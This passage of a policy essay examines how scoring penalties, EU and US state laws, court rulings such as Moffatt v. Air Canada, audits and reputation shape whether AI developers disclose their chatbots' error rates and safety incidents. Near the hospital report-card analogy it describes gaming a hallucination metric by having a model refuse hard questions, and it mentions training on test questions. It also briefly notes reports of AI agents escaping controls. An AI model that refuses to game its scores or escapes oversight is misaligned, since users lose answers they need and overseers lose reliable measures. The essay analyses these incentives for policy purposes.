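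Anthropic reports its own net accuracy score, which counts wrong answers against a model. Even so, Anthropic says that its newer model, Mythos 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. OpenAI's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign numerical values to them. Neither company's statement specifies what penalties the company uses in training.

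Outsiders can also penalize wrong answers without a developer's cooperation. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The products are not told about this rule, so the test measures how they behave for customers.

### Users who want an answer

A developer that adopted these penalties might score well on the benchmark but lose users. GPT-5 thinking mini gave no answer to half the SimpleQA questions, though those questions are unusually hard. People in Nahar and colleagues' experiment preferred even false answers to refusals, and Kireyev found that refusals made some users less likely to continue a conversation.

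Nahar and colleagues' ratings suggest that guessing would please users more than refusing whenever the guess was more than about 33% likely to be right, even if users discovered every false answer and gave it the lowest rating. A developer training its model to please users would therefore set the penalty for a wrong answer at only about 0.5. A more careful developer that set the penalty at 3 would have its model answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. The careful developer would get lower ratings on questions where the model's chance of being right fell between those two levels, and the gap would be wider if users missed some of the errors.

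Developers don't have to train AI systems to match users' tastes, though they still have to sell the result. Some of the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested penalized vague replies more than users did.

The right penalty also depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. They concede that users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, which makes tests with a stated penalty somewhat artificial. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I'm not certain, but I think it's 1987". Such answers might satisfy users who dislike refusals, although Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing to reuse a search engine that hedged in the first person.

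### What the laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to label AI-generated content. It doesn't require a company to disclose its chatbot's purpose. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its influence, while the "AI" label had almost no effect.

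The other duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit. Their makers must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits. These instructions go to the company that deploys the system, not to rejected applicants, and the rule usually doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. The duty was originally due to start in August 2026. Amendments proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 move it to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

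No U.S. federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has escaped its controls, according to Fischer and Presta. Three states require large developers to report "critical safety incidents".

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
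| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours |

All three laws define these incidents in essentially the same narrow way. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, so the deadlines might not have applied to any of the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026. The EU also requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but the Act's definition arguably excludes the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

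The maximum fine for a large developer is much higher in the EU than in New York. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of revenue for any of them. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the state will discover a hidden incident, the fine adds at most $200,000 to the expected cost of hiding it. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide sales. For a company with sales of $10 billion, the same 20% chance would add as much as $60 million.

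These laws mostly concern disasters and security, so a user who wants to know whether a chatbot is reliable on drug doses will learn little from them.

### Who pays for a false answer?

Courts can raise *e* without a new law. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. As Blanchard and colleagues report, the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

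Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure gives companies only limited protection from liability. A company that can't escape liability with a warning has less reason to post one, but more reason to correct the chatbot or make it admit when it doesn't know.

The case is a weak deterrent by itself. The airline had to pay only about C$800, and few people will go to a tribunal over a sum like that. If a chatbot's wrong answers cost 1,000 passengers C$600 each and ten of them claimed, the airline would pay C$6,000 for C$600,000 of harm.

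The bill also went to the airline rather than to a company that develops AI models. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar pattern in court cases, where judges have punished lawyers for filing citations that an AI had invented, treating them as the lawyers' failure to check rather than an excusable fault in the tool. This kind of liability affects developers only indirectly, through customers who now have something to lose. An airline or law firm that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has good reason to ask suppliers for error rates, and can test the answers better than a passenger can.

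### Hygiene grades and nutrition labels

Compulsory disclosure has a much longer history in other industries. Erlei and colleagues review this research in the paper that reports their simulated AI market. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades prominently, they improved their practices, and customers moved towards the better-graded ones. When nutrition labelling was voluntary, makers of healthier products tended to use it, while makers of less healthy ones often did not. Compulsory labels showed the bad features too, which changed what people bought and left them better off.

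The restaurants' response suggests that having to disclose a fault can lead a business to reduce it, whereas the disclosure condition assumes that the fault stays the same. A restaurant that expects a bad grade can clean its kitchen. Likewise, an AI developer that must publish its error rate on medical questions can spend more on reducing it, and may never have to announce a bad one.

But AI is harder to grade than a kitchen. An inspector can summarise cleanliness in one letter, and every diner wants a clean kitchen. A single grade for a chatbot would average the quality of its summaries with that of its legal citations, and users need to know about those separately. Erlei and colleagues caution that the effects of disclosure vary widely, and that most of the evidence comes from fairly simple products.

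Companies can also improve a grade without improving the product. When American health authorities published "report cards" on hospitals and doctors, some providers responded by choosing patients more selectively. A surgeon might have 80 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 10% die, for an overall death rate of 3.6%. By turning away the very ill patients, the surgeon could cut that rate to 2% without operating any better.

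An AI developer could do the same by making its model refuse difficult questions. A model that refused everything would have a hallucination rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three for accuracy or for the score after penalties. That doesn't mean Google gamed the test, but Argon would have ranked first if labels gave only the hallucination rate. Publishing accuracy as well makes the trade-off visible.

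Developers could also train a model on the test questions. Artificial Analysis guards against this by keeping some of its questions private. When it compared 86 models on the public and private questions, their scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign so far that developers are doing this.

### Mandates, audits and reputation

In the earlier example, the developer has *d* = 10, *e* = 25 and a 20% chance of exposure (*p*). If only one of these changed, honesty would become the better choice once *d* fell below 5, *p* rose above 40% or *e* rose above 50. Mandates, outside audits and reputation affect these three values differently.

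| | Cost of disclosure (*d*) | Chance of exposure (*p*) | Cost of exposure (*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Falls if rivals must disclose too | Unchanged unless somebody checks | Rises by the fine |
| Outside audit | May fall, because customers can believe the good figures | Rises for whatever the auditor examines | Rises if the auditor can show that the company knew |
| Reputation | Falls slowly as admissions prove accurate | Unchanged | Rises with the future sales at stake |

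Developers benefit from staying silent about their systems' limits mainly because nobody finds out, and only audits address that directly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Under a voluntary agreement with the White House, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report that month. These audits mainly concern safety controls, so they won't necessarily expose a chatbot's weakness in tax law. Auditors who depend on the company for their fee may also hesitate to report bad news, much as advisers with a conflict of interest did in the coin-jar experiments.

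Relying on reputation to keep developers honest requires no public money and can discourage faults that no law covers. It works least well where users can't discover the fault themselves, because a developer's reputation suffers only if the fault is exposed. It also has little effect on a company that expects to run out of money before its customers find out.

Because the condition multiplies the chance of exposure (*p*) by its cost (*e*), two modest changes can together make candour pay when neither would alone. Raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 30% brings the expected cost of silence to 7.5, and raising the cost of exposure from 25 to 40 brings it to 8, both below the 10 needed for candour to pay. Making both changes brings it to 12. A trial that tests fines and inspections separately may therefore make each look useless, even if they would work together.

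### The case against mandates

A law can require a company to disclose risks but can't easily make the disclosure informative. In Chincholikar and Chawla's study of securities filings, companies that had suffered a publicised AI incident mostly described risk to investors in general terms. A duty to "describe known limitations" could have the same result, with every chatbot developer stating on its website that its system may be inaccurate.

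Compliance also costs money, and much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it brings in $500 million a year, and 10% if it brings in $10 million. New York deals with this by exempting smaller developers, which leaves their users without the protection.

Even accurate disclosures can be useless, as the "AI" label on the campaign chatbot was. Erlei and colleagues argue from their results that simple, enforceable rules may work better than complex, detailed reporting. In their market, showing accuracy scores helped people enough to offset a doubling in the share of bad AI systems, from three in ten to six in ten.

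The results also show how a simple rule can fail. When nine in ten systems were bad, the scores barely helped, because most of the high scorers were bad too. A label becomes less useful as more makers of bad products learn how to earn it, and making it compulsory gives them a stronger reason to try.

A duty to report failures can discourage companies from looking for them, and this is the hardest objection to answer by rewriting the label. California's 24-hour deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that reviews few of its test runs will face few deadlines. A legislature could require developers to review a minimum share of their runs, chosen at random, and to publish the number reviewed beside the number of failures. An auditor could then check the number reviewed against the company's logs.
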